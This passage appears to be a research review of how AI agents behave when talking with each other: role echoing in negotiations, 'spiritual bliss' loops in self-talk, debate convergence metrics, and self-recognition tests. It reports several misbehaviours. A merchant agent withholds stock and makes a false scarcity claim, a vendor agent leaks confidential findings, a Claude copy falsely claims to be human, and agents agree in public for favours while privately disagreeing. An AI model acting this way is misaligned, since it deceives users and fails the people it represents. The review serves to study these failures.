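Fading instructions alone also cannot explain why customers slip more than sellers, since both agents' prompts get older at the same rate. The two explanations work better together. As the role prompt loses influence, each agent falls back on its training as an assistant, which makes it sound like a seller. A judge looking for changes of role would notice this in the customer but not in the seller.

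Seller agents may also give too much away. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, a buyer and a seller settled ten terms, including price, colour and warranty, and each had a private score. When only the seller received a ranked list of what the buyer wanted, the buyer's score rose and the seller's fell. The seller's model could identify the buyer's priorities but often used them to accommodate the buyer. The seller kept its role, so this was not echoing, but both behaviours could come from training models to be helpful.

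The Salesforce team did not look at activations, so its study cannot show what changes inside a model when it echoes. Jeong and colleagues measured a "user" activation that fades, which fits the combined explanation, though they studied simulated users and not negotiators. The activation fell with all four kinds of prompt they tried. With demographic details about the user in the prompt, it was higher on average but fell more steeply.

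*ISE* (2026), a method for generating training conversations with agents that operate a computer, includes a "perspective lock" that is meant to keep its simulated user from slipping into the assistant's role. The lock is an instruction to stay in the position of someone providing information. Role prompts had weak results in the Salesforce study, which suggests that such an instruction will not be enough for every model.

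### Newer models

All of the models in *Echoing* are from 2025 or earlier, so its rates are not estimates for current ones. Some of the same researchers have since studied newer agents in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026). They collected more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, in which the agents worked for different people or organisations in areas such as law, security and commerce. They sorted the failures into 20 kinds, none of which is echoing.

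This is encouraging, but the study did not measure an echoing rate, and its largely automated tagging may have missed some failures. The setup had also changed. Agents sent and collected messages through dedicated tools, so a partner's words did not have to arrive as if a human user had typed them, and each agent had a written brief and a private workspace. If echoing has become rare, better models and better separation may both have contributed.

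The newer agents could still fail the people they represented without changing roles. One shopping agent needed eight tents, and the merchant's agent said that it had only two and that the rest would take 18 days to restock. The shopper noticed that this conflicted with the merchant's public shipping board and asked for an explanation. The merchant, which had 40 tents, refused to give its stock figures. The shopper spoke as a customer throughout, but it acted on the merchant's claim and gave up on the purchase.

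As in the earlier study, success scores could miss failures in what the agents said. In a dispute over poor service, a vendor's agent and a client's agent agreed on $24,000 in credits. They passed all ten checks on the result, even though the vendor's agent had revealed confidential findings about the cause of an incident. To catch such failures, an evaluator has to compare what each agent said with the instructions from its own side.

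## Two copies of one model talking with no task

The negotiating agents represented opposing sides. When two copies of a model get the same short prompt and no task, any roles have to come from the conversation itself. Anthropic ran conversations like this for the system card of Claude Opus 4, the document of test results it published with the model in May 2025.

The prompts were minimal, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their language became poetic and spiritual. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or messages of empty space. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a pattern that conversations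 settle into from many different starting points.

Ko and Geiping apply the 90% figure to the whole progression, but Anthropic gives it only for the early interest in consciousness and says "most" for the spiritual endings. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who set up such experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed the same path, though they differed in flavour and exactly where they ended.

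In one typical conversation, the first copy proposed comparing their experiences as AI models. Halfway through, it wrote that the two had traced "a perfect arc from uncertainty to cosmic participation". The second copy agreed and added a comparison with holograms. Near the end they exchanged "Namaste" and then stage directions such as "[Perfect stillness]". Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji, though five in six transcripts contained none.

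The last stages depended on the copies being unable to end the conversation. When Anthropic let them end it at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically finished before the spiritual talk, the emoji and the silence. Normally, the relay program prompts them for another message after every goodbye, as it did in CAMEL's repeated farewells. Some of the near-silence may therefore occur because the copies have finished talking but cannot leave.

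Opus 4 also reached the spiritual bliss state outside self-talk, though having a task made this less common. In automated safety audits, another model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour, while the model under test has a task or a role. About 13% of these conversations reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns. In one, Opus 4 began by planning a network of darknet sites and ended with lines about a gateless gate and a wordless word.

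### Other endings in later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself, starting from variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those by the newer Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Opus 4.6 most often discussed how much of the exchange was a performance (46%), and Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50%), especially about its own experience.

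In 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations, the copies ended in spiritual bliss, which now meant long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity signs and celebratory emoji. Anthropic found no such endings from the 4.5 generation onwards. In 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's, the messages shrank to single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but in 55% of its conversations the copies ended up talking in circles about being unable to end the conversation.

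In one of these conversations, the two copies questioned whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One promised to let any further symbol be the last word. The other thanked it for "taking on the holding" and declared its own message the last word, but the next message was a turtle emoji.

Mythos Preview also tends to wind down conversations with people earlier than they expect, so the endless goodbyes between two copies look like an ordinary habit of the model.

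For Opus 4.1, spiritual bliss depended heavily on the partner's task. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers 1,160 audit conversations with the model, each 24 to 64 turns long. Spiritual statements were rare in them, with no clear change from Opus 4. The auditor ran on Opus 4, a very closely related model, but it had a scenario to carry out, whereas a copy in self-talk has no task except to respond.

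### Why the figures for Opus 4 changed

Opus 4 appears to discuss consciousness much less in the 2026 comparison than it did in 2025. Anthropic shows its new results only in charts, but *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of those charts, reports consciousness as the dominant topic in about 35% of Opus 4's conversations.

Anthropic does not explain the change, but the two figures count different things. The 2025 figure of 90% to 100% counts every conversation in which the copies soon began to explore consciousness, self-awareness or existence, whatever they discussed afterwards. The 2026 figure counts only conversations in which consciousness was the main topic. A conversation that opens with consciousness and then spends 20 turns on gratitude could count in the first figure but not in the second.

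Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the spiritual ending. In 2025 it described emoji exchanges and empty messages as common parts of the spiritual phase, but in 2026 it counted them as separate end states. The prompts were also worded differently, so the two sets of results cannot show whether Opus 4 behaved differently.

Different definitions of spiritual bliss may also explain why *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) found it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, when Anthropic had found none in the 4.5 generation. In the study, seven models each held five conversations with a copy of themselves, with 30 messages from each speaker. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B settled into spiritual bliss within the first half. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

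Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a broader definition of bliss than Anthropic did. An AI judge, Sonnet 4.5 itself, sorted the conversations into six phases, and they counted either of the last two, meditative talk or extreme compression into symbols, as bliss. Some of these conversations might count as emoji exchanges in Anthropic's scheme. The researchers also told each copy in the prompt that it was talking to another AI agent and asked it to engage "authentically and thoughtfully", which may have encouraged reflection.

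They suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model or prompt. The results only partly support this. Models from more than one company entered the state, but all these conversations began with the same prompt and the greeting "Hello!", and three of the seven models rarely entered it.

Results for the newest Claude models are harder to find. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Opus 5 (July 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) have no section on self-talk in their tables of contents.

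### Different endings at different companies

In February 2026, researchers ran a similar test on models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Two copies of each model talked for 30 turns, starting from one of five invitations, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." The system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Each of the leading models tended to end its conversations in its own way, whichever invitation it received.

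Copies of GPT-5.2 designed protocols and frameworks. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into barely readable wordplay. Another pair turned a big question into a set of governance rules and then kept refining the procedures. One model spent 30% to 50% of its turns saying goodbye, in messages that shrank from paragraphs to single words and then to punctuation marks.

Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others. In one conversation, the second copy criticised the first one's opening message as a way of seeming open while controlling the discussion, and the first conceded several of the points. This difference in behaviour faded, and the copies later exchanged farewells and blank messages. They knew from the start that they were both AIs, so their system prompt may have told them.

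Copies of some models repeated each other word for word. File compression gives a crude measure of this, because repetitive text compresses to a smaller size. Conversations between copies of Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, compressed to about 1/57 of their original size, compared with between 1/12 and 1/9 for most of the leading models.

Telling a model to avoid its usual ending did not reliably work. One system prompt banned GPT-5.2 from designing frameworks, numbering versions, writing code or making decision trees. The copies began with a relaxed exchange about busy days that all feel the same. By turn 22, one was asking the other to choose two words from a menu so that it could select the right advice.

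### Two assistants waiting for a user

The researchers also had two copies of GPT-5.2 talk about climbing. The first asked what kind of climbing the second did, how skilled it was and what it wanted to improve, and offered to tailor its advice. The second replied that it did not climb but could help with whichever style the first preferred. It then asked for the same kind of information and offered a plan.

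Neither copy climbs, so neither needed advice on climbing. Each had its partner in the user slot, but the system prompt had told both to be assistants, so both were there to give advice and neither was there to ask for it. In the CAMEL and hotel conversations, by contrast, an agent started as the user or customer and then abandoned that role.

The two copies had no task, so they invented one. They imagined an argument about whether one gym's difficulty grades are softer than another's and wrote a line for someone to use in it. They polished the line and shortened it to "Grades are local." By the end they were only sending that line back and forth, and a reader could not tell them apart.

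One copy briefly took the user's role in another GPT-5.2 conversation, about a "Growth Contract" for career planning. The first copy asked for a job function, a field and a constraint. The second asked for the same three things because it could not guess its partner's situation. The first answered that it had no job and needed the second copy's details. The second then wrote only "Function: engineering" as the user before going back to proposing career projects in the same message.

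Assigning the user's role to one copy doesn't solve the problem, because the same model still writes the user's lines, with the same tendency to escalate or say goodbye. With Grok it worked at first, as the "user" complained about a spreadsheet and the assistant explained pivot tables, but several turns later both were writing in excited capitals about fantasy football, a video game and craft beer. In a Claude pair, the "user" kept finding new ways to leave, such as closing its laptop, and the two exchanged heart emoji.

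Combining a fixed topic with the ban on frameworks changed how GPT-5.2 talked. In three runs the copies stayed on climbing and spoke as if they were climbers, comparing in detail how they lost their grip. A person who knew the sport thought they sounded like people who had read a lot about climbing but never done it. The copies dropped the adviser's role together, and both took on the role of climber.

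In one conversation, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the label for a human's turn, apparently by mistake, then announced that the conversation was finished and said it had been a human facilitator all along. When a researcher continued the conversation and asked whether it had really been a human, it said yes. It said it was Claude only when the researcher pressed it to choose between "human" and "Claude". Writing the label probably led the copy to claim it was human, since a model that has just written a human's label will tend to continue with what a human might say.

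### How later training changes the ending

Comparing Claude, GPT and Grok can't show why their conversations end the way they do, because the models differ in too many ways. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, can be studied more closely because the institute publishes versions saved during training. The researchers also had copies of these versions talk to each other.

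The most rigid loops came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example replies. Copies of one early version repeated offers of help with ever longer chains of postscripts. At step 6,000, every conversation fell into an exact loop. In some loops, both copies sent the same paragraph. In another, one copy kept explaining that as an AI it had no personal desires, and the other kept thanking it for its understanding.

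Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, made the conversations varied again. The copies produced coding tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot moved forward. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for good answers. Early in this stage, the copies discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four of the five conversations had shrunk to short meditative lines. Conversations between the finished OLMo models had no single ending as distinctive as GPT-5.2's designs.

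The sequence is suggestive at best, because there were only five conversations for each version and the versions came from more than one OLMo model. Still, it indicates that training after the first, general stage can change the style of the ending and how rigidly the copies repeat themselves.

### Why the conversations settle

Ko and Geiping describe several explanations. One, which they credit to the writer Scott Alexander, is that two copies amplify a small bias. Suppose a model returns whatever warmth it receives with 5% added. After n replies the warmth is

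wₙ = w₀ × 1.05ⁿ,

which makes it almost 19 times as strong after 60 replies. If a different partner returned 10% less warmth than it received, each pair of replies would multiply the warmth by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945, and it would fade. The numbers are invented, but they show why a tendency too slight to notice with a human could dominate a conversation between copies. Real conversations cannot intensify forever, so they level off at something extreme, such as a page of emoji.

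This fits spiritual bliss well, because the transcripts build up gradually and each copy takes up the other's phrases and adds to them. It fits GPT-5.2's climbing loop less well, because those messages became shorter and plainer. It also doesn't explain why Claude was biased towards spirituality.

Another explanation is the absence of a human, who would usually bring a purpose to the conversation, change the subject and get bored. Ko and Geiping, drawing on Lu and colleagues, suggest that without a human the model's character settles into whatever mode its training reinforced most. Anthropic saw something similar in its 2026 comparison, where some copies invented a small task at first but dropped it within a few turns.

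A lack of direction alone does not seem to determine how these conversations end. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with a user who sent only "hi", over and over. The model often responded by inventing long stories with recurring characters, including a shelf of prime numbers with names like Gerald and Maureen. With a copy of itself, it more often ended up discussing why the conversation would not end. The comparison is informal, because repeated greetings encourage a model to count them and mark milestones, but it suggests that the copy's replies affect the ending, not only the absence of a human.

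The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a third account, which Ko and Geiping also discuss. Developers train a model to play an assistant but never fully define the character. The model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data, and a conversation without a task leaves many gaps. This would explain why the endings of these conversations changed so much between generations of Claude, as Anthropic changed the character. The account is hard to test because the model could fill the gaps with almost anything.

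The researchers who ran the cross-company conversations suspected that models were reverting to behavior from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. They thought unusual conversations might weaken the effects of the later training that turned the model into an assistant. The OLMo results fit poorly with this idea, because the most rigid loops consisted of polite assistant phrases, which come from later training, and some of the later versions were less repetitive.

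Once a passage has appeared several times in a context, a model is more likely to write it again, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. Ko and Geiping cite research by Wang and colleagues in which a single model repeatedly paraphrased a text until it alternated between two versions. Because this happened without a second speaker, a two-message loop between copies is not by itself evidence about how they relate to each other.

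These explanations probably apply to different endings. Amplification fits the build-up to bliss, the lack of a user fits GPT-5.2's competing offers of help, and repetition accounts for the exact loops. The farewells were endless simply because the program kept prompting the copies for messages after they had finished.

### One identity or two similar speakers

In several of these endings, the copies meet the definition of single-entity behaviour because they have the same role and style, and sometimes send the same words. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tracked each conversation through numerical representations of its messages and found that the two speakers followed similar paths.

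Copies of a model that never talked to each other also ended up alike. Anthropic's 2025 test paired 400 copies into 200 separate conversations, yet all 200 transcripts contained the word "consciousness" and 99.5% contained "eternal". In the study by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, conversations from the same model finished close together, and in Ko and Geiping's debates the models' final replies formed measurably separate groups. The resemblance between conversation partners can therefore be explained without any special connection between them.

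The set-up also tends to make the two copies more alike. Their conversation histories differ mainly in the role tags, and once both copies have written in the same style for 20 turns, the text under one tag is very similar to the text under the other.

Different models can also converge on the same wording. In the cross-company study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote vows to it. Sonnet then warned that they were only repeating and amplifying their own output, and Grok agreed that they should stop. They ended by sending each other the same line, "Synchroil rests", between identical symbols. Each had picked up the other's language; the matching words cannot come from shared weights, because two companies trained the models separately.

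Not all loops make the speakers identical. In the OLMo exchange about personal desires, one copy always gave the explanation and the other always gave thanks. This is a shallow kind of differentiation, because the copies had no separate aims and chance may have decided which one got which line.

The evidence so far therefore favours two similar speakers reinforcing each other. It does not exclude some merging within a pair as well, which would make partners more alike than copies of the model that had never talked to each other. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a method that could measure this. They gave a model a finished conversation, with one speaker's turns tagged as its own, and then asked it survey questions about its view of the world. After self-talk, models more often endorsed the idea that nature is conscious and less often favoured mechanical explanations. They also gave safe answers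 to harmful science questions more often, though this may have little to do with spirituality, since a DeepSeek conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect.

Researchers could give both speakers the same survey separately, showing each the conversation from its own side. If partners agreed with each other no more often than with copies from other conversations, their shared ending would reflect the model's habits. If they agreed more often, the next step would be to show the transcript to a copy that had not taken part, because reading the conversation could be enough to produce the same agreement.

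## Debates between copies of one model and between different models

Unsurprisingly, two copies without a task end up sounding alike, since they have no instruction to differ. A debate gives each copy its own side. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates between a supporter and an opposer on 20 contested topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. The two agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed-play.

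The roles were weaker than their names suggest, because the system prompt included no instruction to win, defend a side or resist persuasion. It placed each agent in a "vibrant online discussion forum" and called for thoughtful opinions. The line "Intrinsically, you believe in this viewpoint" was followed by a statement for or against the proposal, such as that tuition-free college could reduce student debt. An agent that came round to its partner's view was arguably still acting as a forum member would.

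The mixed debates used seven models, mostly small and cheap ones such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for ten turns, because of its cost. Larger or newer models may behave differently.

### Where each model's debates end

A program called an embedding model represents each reply as 384 numbers. These work as coordinates, so the distance between two replies can be measured as it would be on a flat map. Replies with similar content are usually close together. Subtracting the topic average keeps replies about zoos and taxes from being far apart simply because their subjects differ.

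A model's final replies in its self-play debates form a cloud of points. Ko and Geiping call the area that a cloud occupies a basin, and they measure how separate it is with a *basin separation score*. For model A,

S(A) = (average squared distance between A's final replies and those of the nearest other model) ÷ (average squared distance of A's final replies from their own centre).

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, a small Nvidia model, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as separation and conclude that every model has its own region.

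However, the score can never fall below 1. It would be 1 if the other model's replies all landed at the centre of A's cloud, and 2 if the other model produced the same final replies as A. Only four of the eight models scored above 2, and GPT-4o mini barely did, at 2.05. For Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus, the score is no evidence of a separate region.

Other results support some separation. The models' average paths started close together and moved apart over the turns. Ko and Geiping also calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Grouping the final replies by model gave 0.07, which is weak but higher than almost all random groupings produced. Grouping them by topic gave −0.03. They conclude that the final regions depend on the model rather than the topic, but they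 had already removed much of the topic's influence by subtracting the topic averages.

The regions are also broad. Only the replies of Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more uniform across topics as their debates went on. The other five models' final replies were more spread out than their first ones.

Each model's debates moved towards an area of their own even when both copies were neutral discussants with no assigned side. The researchers repeated some of the supporter and opposer debates three times, and these ended in similar places each time.

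In the transcripts, Nemotron's debate with itself about violent video games ended with both copies repeating slogans word for word. Copies of GPT-4.1 nano, discussing phones in schools, ended up exchanging near-identical paragraphs about responsible citizenship. Copies of Claude Opus moved from careful concessions to lines such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." That ending resembles the meditative endings of self-talk, although these copies had a topic and opposing viewpoints.

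### How far partners move each other

Mixed-play shows whether a different partner changes where a model ends up. Suppose for simplicity that all replies lie on a single line. Model A's debate with its copy ends at 0, and model B's ends at 10. When A and B debate each other, A's last reply is at 2 and B's is at 5. The distance between them has shrunk from 10 to 3, so the *pair contraction* is

C = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

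*Partnerward pull*, α, is how far a model moves from its own self-play ending towards its partner's, as a fraction of the distance between the two endings. A moved 2 units out of 10, so its α is 0.2. B moved 5, so its α is 0.5. A's *dominance* over B is B's α minus A's, or 0.3. A positive value means that B moved further towards its partner's ending than A did.

Real replies can also move sideways, so the full formula counts only movement in the partner's direction:

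α(A) = (m_A − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) ÷ |s_B − s_A|².

Here s_A and s_B are the two self-play endings, and m_A is A's ending in the mixed debate. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

The 17 reported pairings include Grok with Qwen twice, once in each order. The distance between the two models shrank by 23.6% on average, so most pairs moved closer but stayed distinguishable. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI, closed 68% of the distance between them, while Grok and Gemini Flash moved no closer to each other.

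| Model | Separation score in self-play | Average pull towards partners |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | (self-play only) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.59 |

Claude Haiku moved least and pulled its partners most. Its dominance was 0.54 over Nemotron, 0.51 over GPT-4o mini, 0.48 over Gemini Flash and 0.26 over Grok, but only 0.04 over Qwen, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 nano yielded most, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, and it may yield less to other models. Qwen pulled Grok more than Grok pulled Qwen, by similar amounts in both orders.

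Part of the contraction may come from how the endings are compared. The two mixed-play endings come from the same conversation, while the two self-play endings come from separate conversations that may have ended on different parts of the topic. Two speakers answering each other will usually discuss the same thing, even if neither adopts the other's manner. A fairer test would take A's ending from one debate with B, and B's ending from another debate with A on the same topic. If these were just as close, sharing a conversation would not explain the contraction.

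The pull measure is also biased if a model's endings vary from run to run. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost every ending lies near the edge of its model's cloud of endings, so the centre of the cloud and the partner are usually both on the inner side of that ending. Another debate with a copy would therefore tend to end slightly closer to the partner, even though the partner took no part. This may make models with scattered endings, such as Nemotron, look more yielding than they are. The bias cannot explain Haiku's lead over Gemini Flash, because Haiku's endings had about four times the variance of Gemini's, which should have made Haiku look weaker.

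Sideways movement was 0.82 of the distance between the self-play endings, but ordinary variation between topics would produce about 0.75. When the researchers averaged each model's endings across topics before measuring, contraction rose to 44% and the direction of dominance reversed in 7 of the 17 pairings. They rely on the topic-by-topic results, which are the source of the other figures given here.

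### Habits that spread between partners

To interpret the movement, Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each reply for traits such as agreement and flattery. About a third of Haiku's argumentative moves were comments on the conversation itself, while no other model's share was much above 12%. Haiku's partners also commented on the conversation more than they had with their own copies, by an average of 15 percentage points.

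In a debate with Gemini Flash Lite about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation as well. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini picked up Gemini Flash Lite's flattery. Soon the two kept praising each other's inspiring dedication and made almost no arguments.

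Some of Haiku's partners also used more bold text and mentioned being an AI more often. These mentions are closer to a change of role than the bold text is, because the prompt presented the agents as members of a discussion forum. But the prompt didn't describe them as human, so an agent could say it was an AI without contradicting its instructions.

### Repetition between two base models

Some pairs of different models end up writing the same sentences, as Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues found in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025). They connected Mistral Nemo Base, which has 12 billion parameters, to Llama 2 13B. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. The models received no roles or instructions, and each read only its partner's latest output and continued it with up to 50 tokens.

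The researchers ran 50 conversations of 25 turns each, with one output from each model per turn. Each conversation began with a different sentence, taken from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers or novels, or generated by GPT-4o. The researchers judged that 35 of the 50 conversations became repetitive before the end. Some of the others changed subject abruptly or turned into code or lists.

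One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and soon became a list of places. It included the sentence "I like to go to the local pharmacy" and the same sentence about the post office, the library and the bank.

Maiti and colleagues measured this with four kinds of distance between consecutive outputs, which always came from different models. Cosine distance compares the directions of the two embeddings, s₁ and s₂:

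D = 1 − (s₁·s₂) ÷ (|s₁| × |s₂|).

Jaccard distance compares the vocabulary of two texts. It is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct words that appear in both. "I like to go to the local bank" and "I like to go to the local library" share six of their eight distinct words, so their distance is 0.25. Another measure, based on the BLEU score from machine translation, compares short phrases. The last measure tracks changes in how well neighbouring outputs fit together.

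The researchers detected repetition automatically by checking whether a distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. Cosine distance gave the clearest signal. They chose the cutoffs to match conversations they had labelled by hand, so the rule automates their judgment but does not independently confirm it.

Shared weights cannot explain the matching text, as was also true of the Claude and Grok pair that invented "synchroil". But the study does not show two agents losing their separate identities, because neither model had a role or any memory of what it had written earlier. The study also did not test whether either model would have repeated itself as much when continuing its own text.

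*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) confirms that single models get stuck in such loops, and *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes earlier findings that smaller models repeat themselves more often. A partner that copies the loop would keep it going but may not have started it.

The lack of chat training probably also mattered. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models adapt strongly to the style of the person they are talking to, and that models trained to follow instructions generally adapt less than base models. The 70% repetition rate is therefore a poor guide to how often two modern chat agents would get stuck.

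Debate can make the work of different chat models more uniform. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared creative debates with a method that picks an answer by vote. Even when the agents came from different model families, the results of separate debates were more alike than the results of separate votes. The diversity score was 3.29 for debate and 3.41 for voting in one comparison, and 2.63 and 2.89 in another. These differences are small, and the scores measure only the finished work, so the agents may still have played different parts in producing it.

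### Similar replies and opposite positions

Two replies can have similar embeddings even when the models that wrote them disagree. Embeddings mix subject, opinion and style, and some of these count for much more than others. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well several embedding models could find arguments for or against a claim. On one set of arguments, about 40% of the best model's results were on the right topic but argued the wrong side. Extra training reduced this to 2%, so embeddings can represent stance, but ordinary ones capture little of it.

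These embedding models are not very good at measuring style either. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, tested 40 models on tasks such as recognising an author. The model that Maiti and colleagues used, all-mpnet-base-v2, scored about 40 out of 100, compared with about 51 for the best model built for style. Ko and Geiping used all-mpnet-base-v2 to check their results and found much the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one embedding model, but both of the models they used measure mainly meaning and could miss the same things.

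Ko and Geiping therefore measured stance separately. After each turn, the agent read the conversation so far and rated six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the neutral debates between copies, each model settled at its own level, with Grok tending to support the proposals and Haiku staying below the midpoint. The copies did not push each other towards extremes, so the amplification that may explain spiritual bliss does not seem to apply to opinions in general.

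In the mixed debates, where the agents had opposing viewpoints, Gemini, GPT and Qwen drifted towards neutral in both roles, and GPT as an opposer became more supportive. Grok kept an extreme position throughout. Its replies as supporter and as opposer ended close together in the embedding space, but its stated positions stayed far apart, so the two sides would have appeared to merge if judged by embedding distance alone.

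The transcripts suggest that some copies with opposing viewpoints gave up the dispute. Two copies of Gemini Flash Lite, one for medical marijuana and one against it, ended by repeatedly affirming "our shared principles" on regulation, evidence and patient safety. Two copies of GPT-4o mini debating the same topic exchanged compliments and made fewer and fewer new points. The copies of Qwen kept conceding a point and then rebutting it, although technical errors cut off the end of their debate.

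Across the whole study, the judge's agreement score rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, on a scale from −1 to 1. Rebuttals fell from about 16% of argumentative moves to 6%. The judge compares each reply only with the one before it, so the score can rise because one side has given in or because both have moved on to something they never disagreed about. For example, a supporter and an opponent of medical marijuana can both want good evidence and safe patients.

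Copies can keep opposite positions when their roles give them more reason to. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026), two copies of a model spent five rounds discussing a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript early. Each copy had a job whose responsibilities favoured one answer, and had to begin every message with its decision. In the ordinary version, the copies publicly agreed less than 3% of the time for nine of the ten models, and 12% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

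Each agent stated its decision in every message, which may have helped it keep its position by reminding it of that position. Five rounds also leave less time for drift than 20 turns. Still, the result shows that shared weights don't force two copies to agree.

The researchers then gave one agent a social reason to agree, such as a past favour or a future grant that depended on its partner. Copies of GPT-5.4 now publicly agreed in 53% of cases when the reason was in the past and in all cases when it was in the future. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 agreed less often, in 11% and 36% of cases respectively.

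Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also asked each agent for a response that its partner would never see. In the future-reward version, GPT-5.4 kept its original decision in two thirds of these responses, although it had agreed in public every time. One agent in a promotion case wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" to honour its sponsor's influence, but still considered the evidence insufficient.

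The confidential responses show that the agent could still argue its original side after adopting its partner's position in public. They do not reveal a hidden belief, because the promise of confidentiality is part of the prompt and can change the answer. Giving in was also consistent with the agent's role, since the prompt had described someone with something to lose by disagreeing.

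## Whether models can recognise their own writing

Two copies of a model that end a debate with near-identical paragraphs could still keep track of who wrote what if each could recognise its own words without role tags. In tests of this ability, a model's "own" text means anything an instance of the model wrote, usually in an earlier session that the judging instance cannot see. These tests do not measure whether an instance can tell its own words from those of another copy.

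### Four kinds of test

In the simplest test, a model sees two texts and has to pick the one it wrote. Guessing would give a score of 50%. A model can score higher without recognising its own style, by picking the longer text if it tends to write at length, or the better text if it writes better than the other author. Against a stronger author, picking the better text would push its score below 50%, even if it could recognise its own style. Some models also favour the first text or the second, so researchers show each pair in both orders. A model that always picks the first text then gets half right.

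Another test shows a model one text and asks whether the model wrote it. A model that habitually answers "no" can score well without recognising its own writing. If it wrote 100 of 1,000 texts, it can score 90% by denying all of them. The same habit can also hide a real ability to recognise its own writing. When Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models this test in *Know Thyself?*, GPT-5 explained one denial by writing that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea".

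Researchers can also give the model a list of names and ask which model wrote the text. The model then has to know its own name as well as recognise its writing. In the same study, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that OpenAI had not released GPT-5 yet. Most of a model's training text predates its release, so that text may contain little about the model.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models with a version of the security questions that services use to check a customer's identity. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it identify itself. One asked for an invented entity with three unique powers, and another for the number of times the letter "e" appears in a sentence. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.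 A model could pass by noticing a stock opening phrase, or fail because its question drew similar answers from every model.

Adding more answers to choose from lowers a model's accuracy even if its ability to recognise its own answer stays the same. To compare tests with different numbers of answers, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives every answer a random score, adds a bonus X to its own, and picks the highest total. If X is 0, the model is guessing. If X equals one standard deviation of the random scores, the model picks its own answer about 76% of the time from two answers and 49% of the time from five.

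### The disagreement in 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that chat models could often tell their own summaries from those of people and other models. They also trained models to do this better. According to *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), a study that reviews their work, the more accurately a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text, even though people might rate the competing texts about equally.

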